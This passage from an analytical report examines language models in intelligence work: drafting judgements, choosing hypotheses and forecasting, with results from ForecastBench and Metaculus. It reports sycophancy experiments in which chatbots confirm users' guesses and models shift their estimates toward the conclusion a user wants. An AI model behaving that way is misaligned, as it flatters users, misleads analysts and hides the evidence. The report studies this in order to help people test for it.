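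The filter would also need changing for intelligence work. It removes questions about political causes, blame and long-term consequences, as the experts advised. That is reasonable for a relief worker arranging water supplies, but a minister asking about the strait would most want answers to those questions.

### Connecting reports to find a plot

Intelligence analysts also have to find connections that no single report mentions. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024), a Virginia Tech study, tested language models on this task with three exercises used to train analysts. Each exercise mixes reports about a fictional plot with irrelevant ones. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models, all now obsolete.

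With simple prompts, the models mostly summarised the reports. The researchers then gave them a memory called a dynamic evidence tree. As each report arrived, the system searched the tree for related information and prompted the model to decide whether to join the pieces into a hypothesis. This helped most on the largest exercise, which had 111 reports, but the reasoning remained superficial. In an exercise called Sign of the Crescent, the models described people connected with a container ship bound for Boston but did not infer that the ship, which was carrying a dirty bomb, might have something dangerous on board.

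The study also exposed a problem with scoring drafts by a popular measure of similarity in meaning. The measure gave the correct solutions to two different exercises a score of 0.80 against each other, and random text scored 0.77 against one of them. A draft can therefore score well by using the vocabulary of terrorism reporting, even if it describes the wrong plot. To test drafts, a service has to list the connections a good analyst would find and count how many appear.

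Yousuf and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released too late for the full study, did substantially better in preliminary tests. Today's models can also read all 111 reports at once, which removes one of the researchers' main obstacles. The GPT-5 results on cancer papers also suggest improvement, but they concern single documents, and the humanitarian system organised known facts instead of uncovering a hidden plan. These later studies therefore do not establish how well current models connect reports. The solutions to the old exercises may have entered the models' training data, so a service would do better to write new exercises than to repeat the old ones.

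### What a drafted judgement must contain

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, works out what a tool would have to do to meet two of the standards in ICD 203. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team following a suspected spy reports that the driver ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that writes "the subject drove evasively" has replaced these facts with an interpretation.

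McMahon would require the tool to give the facts first, then say that they may indicate counter-surveillance and cite a source that explains why. If a later report showed that somebody else was driving, the tool would have to revise the judgement. To meet the standard on alternatives, it would also have to offer another plausible explanation, state its assumptions and say why the evidence for it was weaker. For the strait, it might have to explain why the evidence favoured real preparation over a bluff.

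A model can produce text in this format on request, but it is harder for it to state the assumptions on which its conclusion depends. An analyst can test a stated assumption by removing it from the material and asking the model for the judgement again. If the model reaches the same conclusion with the same confidence, the conclusion probably did not depend on that assumption.

### The case for model-written drafts

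A model can draft a page in seconds, and the CIA has already used AI to generate one report. But time savings should be measured up to the point when an analyst would sign the page. The humanitarian study measured the system's running time and cost, not how long an expert would need to correct the report. Its results therefore leave the savings for analysts plausible but unproven.

Models can also apply the same format and definitions to every report, which makes it easier to compare this week's with last week's. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models the same texts again, the models overgeneralised at much the same rate. This is some evidence of consistency, but it also means that repeated agreement from the same model is no sign that a draft is right.

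A model could also check drafts automatically, by comparing a draft with its sources and flagging every hedge that the draft omits, or by looking for judgements with no stated alternative. Decostanzi and colleagues used models as judges and considered them a credible proxy for expert review, but their figures do not fully support this. The filter kept only 76 per cent of the questions that people would have kept. When a model judged the relevance of answers, people agreed with 69.5 per cent of its approvals. Approving every answer in the sample that people rated would have achieved 86.3 per cent, so either the two figures come from different samples or the judge added nothing. A check with this level of accuracy can still be useful for raising flags, provided nobody assumes that a draft without flags is sound.

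### The case against them

A draft can anchor its editor, keeping the editor's conclusion too close to the draft's. Psychologists have demonstrated anchoring many times, for example with numerical estimates. If a model writes that a neighbouring state is "likely" to close a strait, an analyst might soften this to "roughly even chance" and feel that the review was thorough. The same analyst might have written "unlikely" if they had started from the evidence.

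Many analysts also discover gaps in an argument by writing it down. An analyst who begins a sentence with "The state recalled its tankers because" may realise that nobody has reported who gave the order. A model will usually complete the sentence smoothly, and the reader will not notice the gap. Junior analysts lose more when a model drafts for them, since much of their training consists of writing weak drafts and defending them.

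In *Strengthening Intelligence for the AI Era*, an opinion article for Centrum Balticum, Baxter argues that handing mental work to AI will erode analysts' rigour no matter how much the models improve. If so, better drafts could make the problem worse, because analysts would have fewer reasons to question them.

These objections are credible, but none of the drafting studies above tested them. An intelligence service could do so by giving two groups of analysts the same file and having one group start from a model's draft and the other from a blank page. The file should have a missing link and support a different conclusion from the draft's. The service could then compare how many analysts in each group notice the missing link, what probability they assign to their conclusion and how long they take. According to The Cipher Brief, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis has said that analysts are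 already experimenting with ways to evaluate and validate AI-assisted insights, so this test would fit with that work.

Until there are results, analysts can get some protection by writing the key judgement, its probability and the main reasons in a few sentences before opening the model's version. If the two differ, the analyst goes back to the reports to find out why. The model can then draft the background sections and summarise individual routine documents, with a person checking a sample of the summaries. A synthesis of conflicting sources needs a full check against the originals before anyone relies on it.

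## Who should frame the question and choose the hypotheses?

Somebody has to choose the question that a key judgement answers before drafting begins. Suppose the defence minister asks whether the neighbouring state will attack shipping in the strait. The analyst looks for the means to attack and signs of preparation, such as stocks of mines, orders to crews and missile batteries along the coast. The analyst then answers with a probability, perhaps "very unlikely".

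Suppose the minister asks instead what the neighbouring state is trying to obtain. The analyst then looks at its demands in the last round of talks, its budget deficit and what it gained from earlier threats. The analyst might conclude that the state wants a share of transit fees and has found that frightening insurers costs less than fighting. Both answers can be correct, but a minister who gets only the first may relax while shipowners quietly begin to pay.

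Analysts continue to make framing choices after they have agreed on the question. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, describe a 2018 study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 on a scale where 1 means no effect. The spread came from how each team set up the problem, including which other factors it considered relevant. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain it.

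### Pfaff's argument that AI enters upstream

Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University argues that generative AI affects analysis at this early point. In her account, older technology changed the inputs to analysis, but people still did the reasoning. A generative model can do part of the reasoning, because it can propose hypotheses and build narratives. It influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, even without stating a conclusion. A colleague can do this too, but a model can do it at every stage, with the same tendencies each time. Pfaff expects this to push analysts towards mainstream interpretations.

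Her contrast with older technology is too sharp. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe research on people who type "caffeine health risks" into a search engine when they want to know about caffeine's effects in general. The results match the slanted query, and the people do not notice. An analyst searching a database of reports could make the same mistake. Batista and Griffiths do distinguish the two technologies, because a search engine selects from existing material, whereas a model generates new text on demand. A model can therefore always write a plausible paragraph about a planned blockade, even if a search for reports of one would find nothing.

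How much a model shapes the frame depends largely on when the analyst starts using it. An analyst who begins by asking the model what to look at in the strait will get a ready-made set of categories. One who has first discussed the question with the minister and written down some explanations already has a frame, though the model may still alter it. Pfaff's article is an argument and reports no experiment on analysts in either position.

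She also maintains that AI cannot think, and remarks that if you ask a language model whether it can generate new knowledge, the answer will be no. That answer is weak evidence, because training shapes a model's descriptions of itself along with the rest of its output. Her main argument doesn't depend on AI being unable to think, since a tool can steer a discussion whether or not it thinks.

### The case for letting a model add hypotheses

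People are not good at this job either. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Most proposed sequences that fitted their first guess and took each success as support. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up", for example, might try 8-10-12. The actual rule was that the numbers had to increase. An analyst who suspects a yearly exercise may likewise look up the dates of past exercises, find a match and stop.

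A model can list twenty explanations in a minute and ten more on request, and it has no reputation to protect by defending its first guess. It can argue against the team's draft when a junior analyst would hesitate to contradict the boss. It can also play the role of people the team can't consult, such as a marine underwriter, a tanker captain or the neighbouring state's finance minister. A small team in a secure building has few other ways to bring in such perspectives.

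A list of hypotheses that is too long also does less harm than one that is too short, because an analyst can delete a silly explanation in seconds but cannot assess one that nobody has thought of. A team that keeps models out of framing altogether therefore assumes that its own list is complete, and the history of intelligence failures gives it little reason to be confident of that.

### Testing explanations against one another

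Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too early. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation, like the minelayers' stores, do not affect the result. The analyst provisionally favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks how much the result depends on one or two items, and notes what future events would change it.

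Here is the method applied to the strait, with invented evidence:

| Evidence | Closure | Exercise | Bluff | Reaction to another navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minelayers take on stores | C | C | C | C |
| The state quietly tells its tankers to leave | C | I | I | C |
| Minelayer crews keep their normal leave | I | C | C | I |
| No foreign warship has come near for a month | C | C | C | I |
| The navy has not issued its usual exercise notice | C | I | C | C |
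| **Items against** | **1** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

The closure and bluff hypotheses are tied, with one item of evidence against each. The tanker order counts against a bluff because a bluff only works if others see it, and the state kept the order quiet. But if the state expected the order to leak, that cell becomes a C and nothing counts against a bluff. Normal leave counts against closure unless the state arranged it to mislead observers.

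A model can fill many of these cells. It can search the reporting for foreign warships and find when the navy usually issues its notice, and an analyst can check both quickly. For the cell that compares the tanker order with the bluff hypothesis, the model can give reasons for each possible mark, but an analyst should choose the mark, because it depends on how this state has handled secrets before and how the source heard of the order. The analyst also has to decide whether two reports from one officer should get separate rows, and whether one inconsistency is serious enough to outweigh several others.

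The choice of columns matters even more. Suppose someone adds a fifth explanation, that the state wants to frighten insurers and never intends to close the strait. All five items fit it, including the tanker order, since insurers can watch the ships leave on tracking websites. It would rank first, with nothing counting against it, and no amount of care with the original four columns would have revealed it. But its score is perfect partly because nobody had looked for evidence against it. The team would now have to find out whether the state's officials have ever shown an interest in insurance prices.

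*GroundWork* (2026) describes software that leaves the choice of hypotheses to the analyst. In its intelligence example, the analyst writes two competing five-year judgements, then evaluates both against a collection of documents. The developers assessed the tool through worked scenarios and expert feedback, which cannot show whether analysts who use it reach better judgements.

### How good are the models' hypotheses?

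In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on forming hypotheses from inconclusive evidence. The researchers built 988 cases from research papers, accident investigations, company filings and reports on computer failures, keeping the facts but removing the conclusions. Each model proposed hypotheses to investigate. Another model compared the proposals in pairs on criteria such as grounding in the facts, breadth and usefulness, and the researchers converted the results into ratings.

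The researchers also entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor. These came fourth overall, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and ahead of the other twelve models. In safety investigations they came second. A model had extracted these hypotheses from the experts' finished reports, so this was not quite a test of models against investigators. Human experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons and produced almost the same overall ranking, although agreement was much weaker in biomedicine.

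The criteria measure how promising a hypothesis looks, not whether it turns out to be true, so a highly rated hypothesis could still be convincing but wrong, as Pfaff warns. None of the cases came from intelligence work, where an opponent may have planted some of the facts.

Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including the analysis of competing hypotheses. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 points to a loss of nearly 60, which was the result for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models. For comparison, about 365 points separated the best model from the worst. The researchers noticed that the techniques could narrow the set of candidate hypotheses. A method designed to correct human habits may not improve a model's work, so a service should compare the model's output with and without it.

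*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) offers a test closer to the work of foresight teams. It compared models with people on the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants start with a development, ask what would happen next, and then ask the same of each answer. The exercise covered four AI products, ranging from companion chatbots already in wide use to a speculative app for assisted dying.

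Six agents running on GPT-4.1 mini went through three rounds, each with a one-word attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90 per cent of the final consequences were risks. After the three rounds, models separated the risks from the benefits and removed duplicates. The researchers ran the process 30 times for each product. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually, some with optional AI help. Another 290 experts rated the resulting risks without knowing their source, and seven senior specialists gave ratings and interviews.

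An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, which amounted to 27 to 47 distinct risks. Experts working without AI listed 7 to 17 risks per product. The raters judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic, meaning that they could affect society at large, while the senior specialists judged about 75 per cent to be systemic. For people without AI help, the systemic share ranged from 12 per cent for one product to 100 per cent for another. People with AI help listed more risks, but their systemic share never exceeded 63 per cent.

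These results are good evidence that models can produce a long list of risks, but weaker evidence that the list is better than one written by people. The agents had instructions to find systemic consequences, defined much as the raters defined them, so part of their lead comes from following instructions. The raters judged the risks proposed by people to be more likely and more severe. Nobody yet knows which risks will occur.

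The agents' lists also had gaps that repetition did not fill. New risks and benefits became scarce after about 20 runs, and the mix of themes hardly changed between runs. Social consequences dominated and environmental ones were almost absent, even when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5 or Llama 3.3. The senior specialists added 19 risks of their own. One asked whether anyone would find out if a child told an AI toy about abuse. Another expected a grey market in drugs to develop around the assisted-dying app. The specialists also set aside risks such as data breaches, which could follow from almost any AI product.

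Models are therefore limited in how well they can stand in for absent stakeholders. Assigning an agent a one-word attitude changed the balance between risks and benefits, but it could not give the agent knowledge of how schools handle a report of abuse. A model playing a marine underwriter may remind the team to think about premiums, but the team should still call an underwriter if it can.

### Do people who share a model think alike?

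Pfaff's prediction about mainstream interpretations has some experimental support. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reviews three studies from 2024, all with models that are now obsolete. In one, essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4. In another, readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. An analyst who uses a model may therefore see only an improvement, while the loss of variety becomes visible when someone compares several teams' lists of hypotheses.

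Pfaff recommends using several models together with human judgement to avoid this. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) casts doubt on the use of several models, because it found that spreading users across AI providers did not restore the lost variety. Similarly, models from two developers both missed environmental risks in the foresight experiment. Variety may not return when people stop using AI, either. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people's ideas remained more alike afterwards.

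*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 agents did better than groups of only people or only agents, and found high-value solutions faster. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 also helped, though less. But the quality of solutions in that task could be measured, so agreeing quickly on a good one was a success. Analysts have no such measure for a hypothesis about a foreign government's intentions, and a group that agrees quickly may have settled on the wrong one.

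These experiments mostly concern creative work, and the effect on analysts may be smaller because the evidence limits which explanations are reasonable. Two teams that both list "exercise" may be right to do so. Still, it takes little effort for each analyst to write a list before seeing a colleague's or a model's, as with key judgements. On an important question, a service could also keep one team away from models until it has submitted its hypotheses, and then compare them with those of a team that used one.

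### Models that agree too readily

A model can also narrow the analysis by following the analyst's lead, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of Wason's puzzle in which the rule to find was that all three numbers were even. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them more sequences, and they could revise their guess over three rounds.

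When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. When the chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to give, only 5.9 per cent did, close to the 8.4 per cent who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each person's guess. Participants also became more confident with the uninstructed chatbot, although few had got any closer to the answer.

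The confirming chatbot did not have to lie, since it was instructed to give only sequences that obeyed the rule. The harm came from how it chose them. Suppose an analyst thinks a closure and an exercise are equally likely and asks a model for reports that point to a closure. The model finds three, each twice as likely to appear if the state is planning a closure as if it is planning an exercise. If the reports had arrived without a search, they would raise the odds of a closure to 8 to 1 (2 × 2 × 2), a probability of 89 per cent. But the analyst asked for reports of this kind and might have found three for an exercise just as easily, so the odds should barely move.

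Having the chatbot challenge people's guesses was only a partial remedy. When it chose sequences that contradicted the person's guess, 14.1 per cent found the rule, about half the rate with random sequences. The puzzle took most people about five minutes online, so the result cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect among trained analysts. It does suggest that analysts should read some reports that nobody selected for or against their view, as well as asking a model to play devil's advocate.

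Analysts can influence a model's answer by saying what they want to show, even if they don't state a belief. Allen and Peterson gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices, in which a merger had raised prices in some departments. With the same data, one prompt asked the model to determine the effect, while others said the user wanted to show that prices had risen or that they hadn't. The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to change their estimates the most. When the user wanted to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects.

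An analyst who writes "I want to show that the state is preparing to close the strait" may mean this as background, though it could be argued that a model that then makes the case is only doing what the user asked. The study is a working paper based on one simulated design, so the link between accuracy and pliability needs testing on other tasks. A team can test its own model by giving it the same file twice, with opposite hoped-for conclusions in the prompt, and checking whether its conclusion changes.

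Both experiments complicate Pfaff's account. She describes a model that shapes the analyst's frame, but in the experiments the user supplies the frame and the model repeats it in what looks like independent support. Her concern about repeated use still holds, because each exchange gives the analyst another apparent confirmation.

### The client's purposes and values

Whether a question is well framed depends on the decision it is meant to inform. If the minister can send warships but has no influence over insurance, the probability of an attack may be what the minister needs. The neighbouring state's aims matter more if the government is about to open talks on transit fees. In *Emergent Intelligence*, three current and former CIA staff expect AI to become a "strategic partner", yet they want officers to guide the development of hypotheses and learn to ask the right questions. They treat this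 as a skill to teach officers and do not consider whether a model could acquire it.

Human analysts have an advantage in framing questions partly because they have information that models lack. An analyst may have heard in a corridor that the finance ministry will not pay for a naval deployment, or noticed at the last briefing that the minister cared mainly about the crews. A service could write much of this down and give it to a model, which might then propose better questions than a new analyst would. This reason for leaving framing to people will therefore weaken as models get more information about the client.

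Somebody has to decide how much risk to sailors is acceptable for the sake of trade, or whether an ally's confidence is worth a higher oil price. The minister may not have decided yet, in which case no document contains the answer. A well-informed model might predict what the minister would choose, but a correct prediction would not give the model the authority to make the choice. Ministers also sometimes work out what they want by arguing about the question. Fröhling and colleagues report that, according to their senior specialists, listing risks together helps people bring out their assumptions and feel responsible for the decisions that follow.

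This principle protects the client's authority more than the analyst's. Analysts have no right to settle the minister's values either, and they already propose questions for the minister to accept or change. A model can propose questions too, as long as someone entitled to speak for the client makes the choice. The prompt should describe the decision the minister faces but not the answer the minister would like to hear. The analyst can then bring the minister two or three versions of the question, including at least one written without the model, and explain what each would leave out.

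## Can models be trusted to make forecasts?

Answering a minister's question often means estimating a probability, and many writers on intelligence want to keep this kind of judgement with people. Forecasting is the strongest challenge to their view, because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. If a model's forecasts are as accurate as an analyst's over hundreds of questions, a service needs another reason to prefer the analyst.

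An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside software that takes it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one built by FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent. Its reasons included the failure of 50 years of vaccine research and the lack of any national count of colds. These are sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

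### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Forecasters get the best Brier score on average, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they believe. If an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × 0.64) = 0.16. Exaggerating to 1.0 raises the expected score to 0.20, and hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

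A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If 5 per cent of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says 0.05 every time will get an average score of about 0.048 without knowing anything about the individual events. Scores are therefore comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.

### How answers leak into a test

The quickest way to test a model is to ask it about events that have already happened. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. This is called leakage, and a little of it can reverse a comparison between a model and analysts. Suppose a model averages 0.20 on questions whose answers haven't leaked, while analysts average 0.18, where lower scores are better. If leaked answers let the model score 0.01 on a fifth of the questions, its overall average falls to 0.162, and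 it appears to be the better forecaster.

Removing the outcomes does not fully solve the problem. FutureSearch tested several models on past questions and found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had known the answers. But the company could not rule out that the model had a subtler advantage because it was trained closer to the dates in question, and so knew the news of that spring better and could search more precisely.

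Live tournaments avoid leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, this is why ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, carries no risk of contamination from training data. The drawback is that forecasts cannot be scored until the outcomes are known. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest time horizons.

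### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's conflict records. Market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The benchmark compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy.

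In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led on both kinds, according to Good Judgment. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, has several models produce forecasts and another weigh their reasoning. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a human lead at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with either equal accuracy or a modest human lead.

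The institute that runs ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical method to compare them with forecasts on newer questions. It acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally debate and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but both objections are fair.

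Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers this significant because such questions often require judgement about one-off events. But forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price, and copying it is a good strategy. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

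*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters directly with market prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price, and none beat it once Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. These results show that the best system and the best people can both keep up with a crowd of bettors. They are weak evidence of how either would do on questions without a market, which usually include an intelligence service's secret questions.

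### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, tests AI systems against a group of human forecasters that it keeps up to date. In February it launched FutureEval, which includes tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. Ten of the Metaculus Pros, the platform's best human forecasters, answer some of the same questions as the bots. Metaculus also projected in February that AI could surpass the Pros by mid-2027.

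Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from geopolitics to sport, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, which it had chosen by their results on other questions, and compared them with the Pros' combined forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, brings the comparison up to date:

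| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The results from 2024 and 2025 are out of date because those bots ran on models that developers have since replaced. The two results from 2026 do not prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be somewhat better.

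In spring the bots did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones. Only nine of the questions were multiple-choice, however. The Pros beat the bots on 64 per cent of all the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual Pros have also kept more of a lead than the Pro team has. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. A service that buys a single bot is unlikely to get the accuracy of the ten-bot team. Adding more bots eventually stops helping, because weak forecasters make the combined forecast less accurate. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

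### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and bots. Its autumn season has a new batch of topical questions each week and $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won a season of the Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

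These final places come from press accounts, but they are consistent with the Metaculus standings shortly before the end. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that AI systems then held five of the top ten places, including first. The author compares such results to exhibition matches, because the Cup is not a controlled contest between people and machines.

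Entrants in the Cup earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, so a bot that revises its forecasts day and night has an advantage over a person with other work to do. A large number of entrants can also make a high rank look better than it is. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. But only 54 of those forecasters had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, which put it in the lower half of that group.

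The win is still good evidence that AI can compete with committed human forecasters on questions like these. Together, the win and the two FutureEval results make it hard to argue that forecasting requires human judgement when the questions are short-term and public.

### From tournaments to intelligence

Questions in forecasting tournaments have precise wording, public evidence and an answer within months. An intelligence service has some questions like this, such as whether a neighbouring state will hold its usual naval exercise by June or how many tankers will pass through a strait next month. Tournament results are relevant to these, though the service would still have to test the system on its own questions.

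Part of the bots' advantage comes from how much public material they can read. For one Cup question, Preseen's agents read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board. That advantage shrinks when the decisive evidence is a report from one source inside the naval ministry. An intelligence service could give the report to a model on a protected network, but tournament results do not show how well it would weigh one secret source against everything in the press.

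Deception makes a model's record on ordinary forecasting questions an even weaker guide to how it will perform on intelligence questions. Nobody has much reason to mislead forecasters about Tesla's deliveries, but a neighbouring state may try to mislead anyone who forecasts its plans. Planted stories could mislead a bot that relies on news reports, and an opponent's bets could mislead one that relies on market prices. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. The newspaper concluded that the system could not yet tell where the market was wrong, and noticing that kind of error is a large part of what an intelligence service pays its analysts to do.

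If a minister asks whether a neighbouring state's leader wants war, there may never be a clear answer. The team can instead ask whether the state will call up reservists by March, which a model can forecast and anyone can later check. But a government might call up reservists to look strong and avoid a war, so even an accurate forecast would leave much of the minister's question unanswered. Someone has to judge how relevant the forecast is to that question.

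There is less evidence on political forecasting alone. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies. Researchers will be able to compare their accuracy directly as the questions resolve, but the expert forecasts cover only six events.

### Long horizons and conditional questions

Forecasting gets harder as the horizon lengthens. Hindustan Times cites 2015 research which found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

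The closest test is a contest to forecast the year ahead, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten with Metaculus. The blog's *Open Thread 419* reports that the best bot in the 2025 contest came 9th of 2,975 participants, and another came 11th. Under the rules in the blog's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, only the forecasts standing on 17 January count, so a bot cannot win that year by updating constantly.

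Testing longer-range forecasts is slow, even when people make them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well. No service could finish a test like this on a model before its developer replaced it. The result should also make analysts cautious about assuming that knowing a region well makes them better at predicting its future.

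Ministers often need a conditional forecast, such as how likely a closure is if they send warships. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts the blogger consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions and were preparing a new test.

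Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Governments tend to send warships when a closure already looks likely, so closures may be more common after warships arrive even if the ships help prevent them. The minister wants to know what difference the ships would make, and scoring ordinary forecasts does not show whether a model can estimate that.

### Rare events

A forecaster can also have a good average score but judge rare events poorly. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance that the strait will close next month. A closure would cost the ministry's shippers £50 million, and rerouting their cargo in advance would cost £2 million. Rerouting is worthwhile if the chance of a closure is above 4 per cent, so a forecast of 2 per cent would wrongly lead the ministry not to reroute.

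Yet their expected Brier scores differ by only (0.06 − 0.02)² = 0.0016. The ministry would need the results of more than 500 similar, independent questions to tell the two forecasters apart with any confidence. FutureEval's spring comparison with the Pros had 99 questions of all kinds, so it cannot show whether a bot would give adequate warning of a coup or a blockade. Human forecasters have the same problem, and few analysts have a scored record on such events.

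### Scenarios are not forecasts

An unlikely scenario can still be useful. The transport ministry's scenario of an open Arctic route may be worth having even at a probability of 5 per cent. A team that dropped every scenario to which a model gave a low probability would lose the ones that challenge the ministry's plans.

A model can still forecast specific developments that would suggest which scenario is becoming more likely. The transport ministry could ask it each year how many cargo ships will use the Arctic route in the next twelve months. The team can use these forecasts to decide when to revisit its scenarios, but the forecasts' accuracy does not measure how useful the scenarios are.

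### People and models forecasting together

Many forecasters already combine their work with a model's. Riviere treats Mantic's AI as another professional forecaster, and Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI over using either alone. The combination may be better, but these accounts of practice come from companies that sell forecasts, and they do not compare a team's results with and without a model. Since many top human forecasters use AI for research, models may already have contributed to some of the human results in recent tournaments.

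When forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, the average of an analyst's forecast and a model's never scores worse than the mean of their two scores. Suppose the analyst's forecast is 0.6 and the model's is 0.8, which gives an average of 0.7. If the event happens, the analyst scores 0.16 and the model 0.04, for a mean of 0.10, while the averaged forecast scores 0.09. If it does not happen, they score 0.36 and 0.64, for a mean of 0.50, and the averaged forecast scores 0.49. The averaged forecast can still score worse than the better forecaster, so averaging is most useful when nobody knows which of the two is better.

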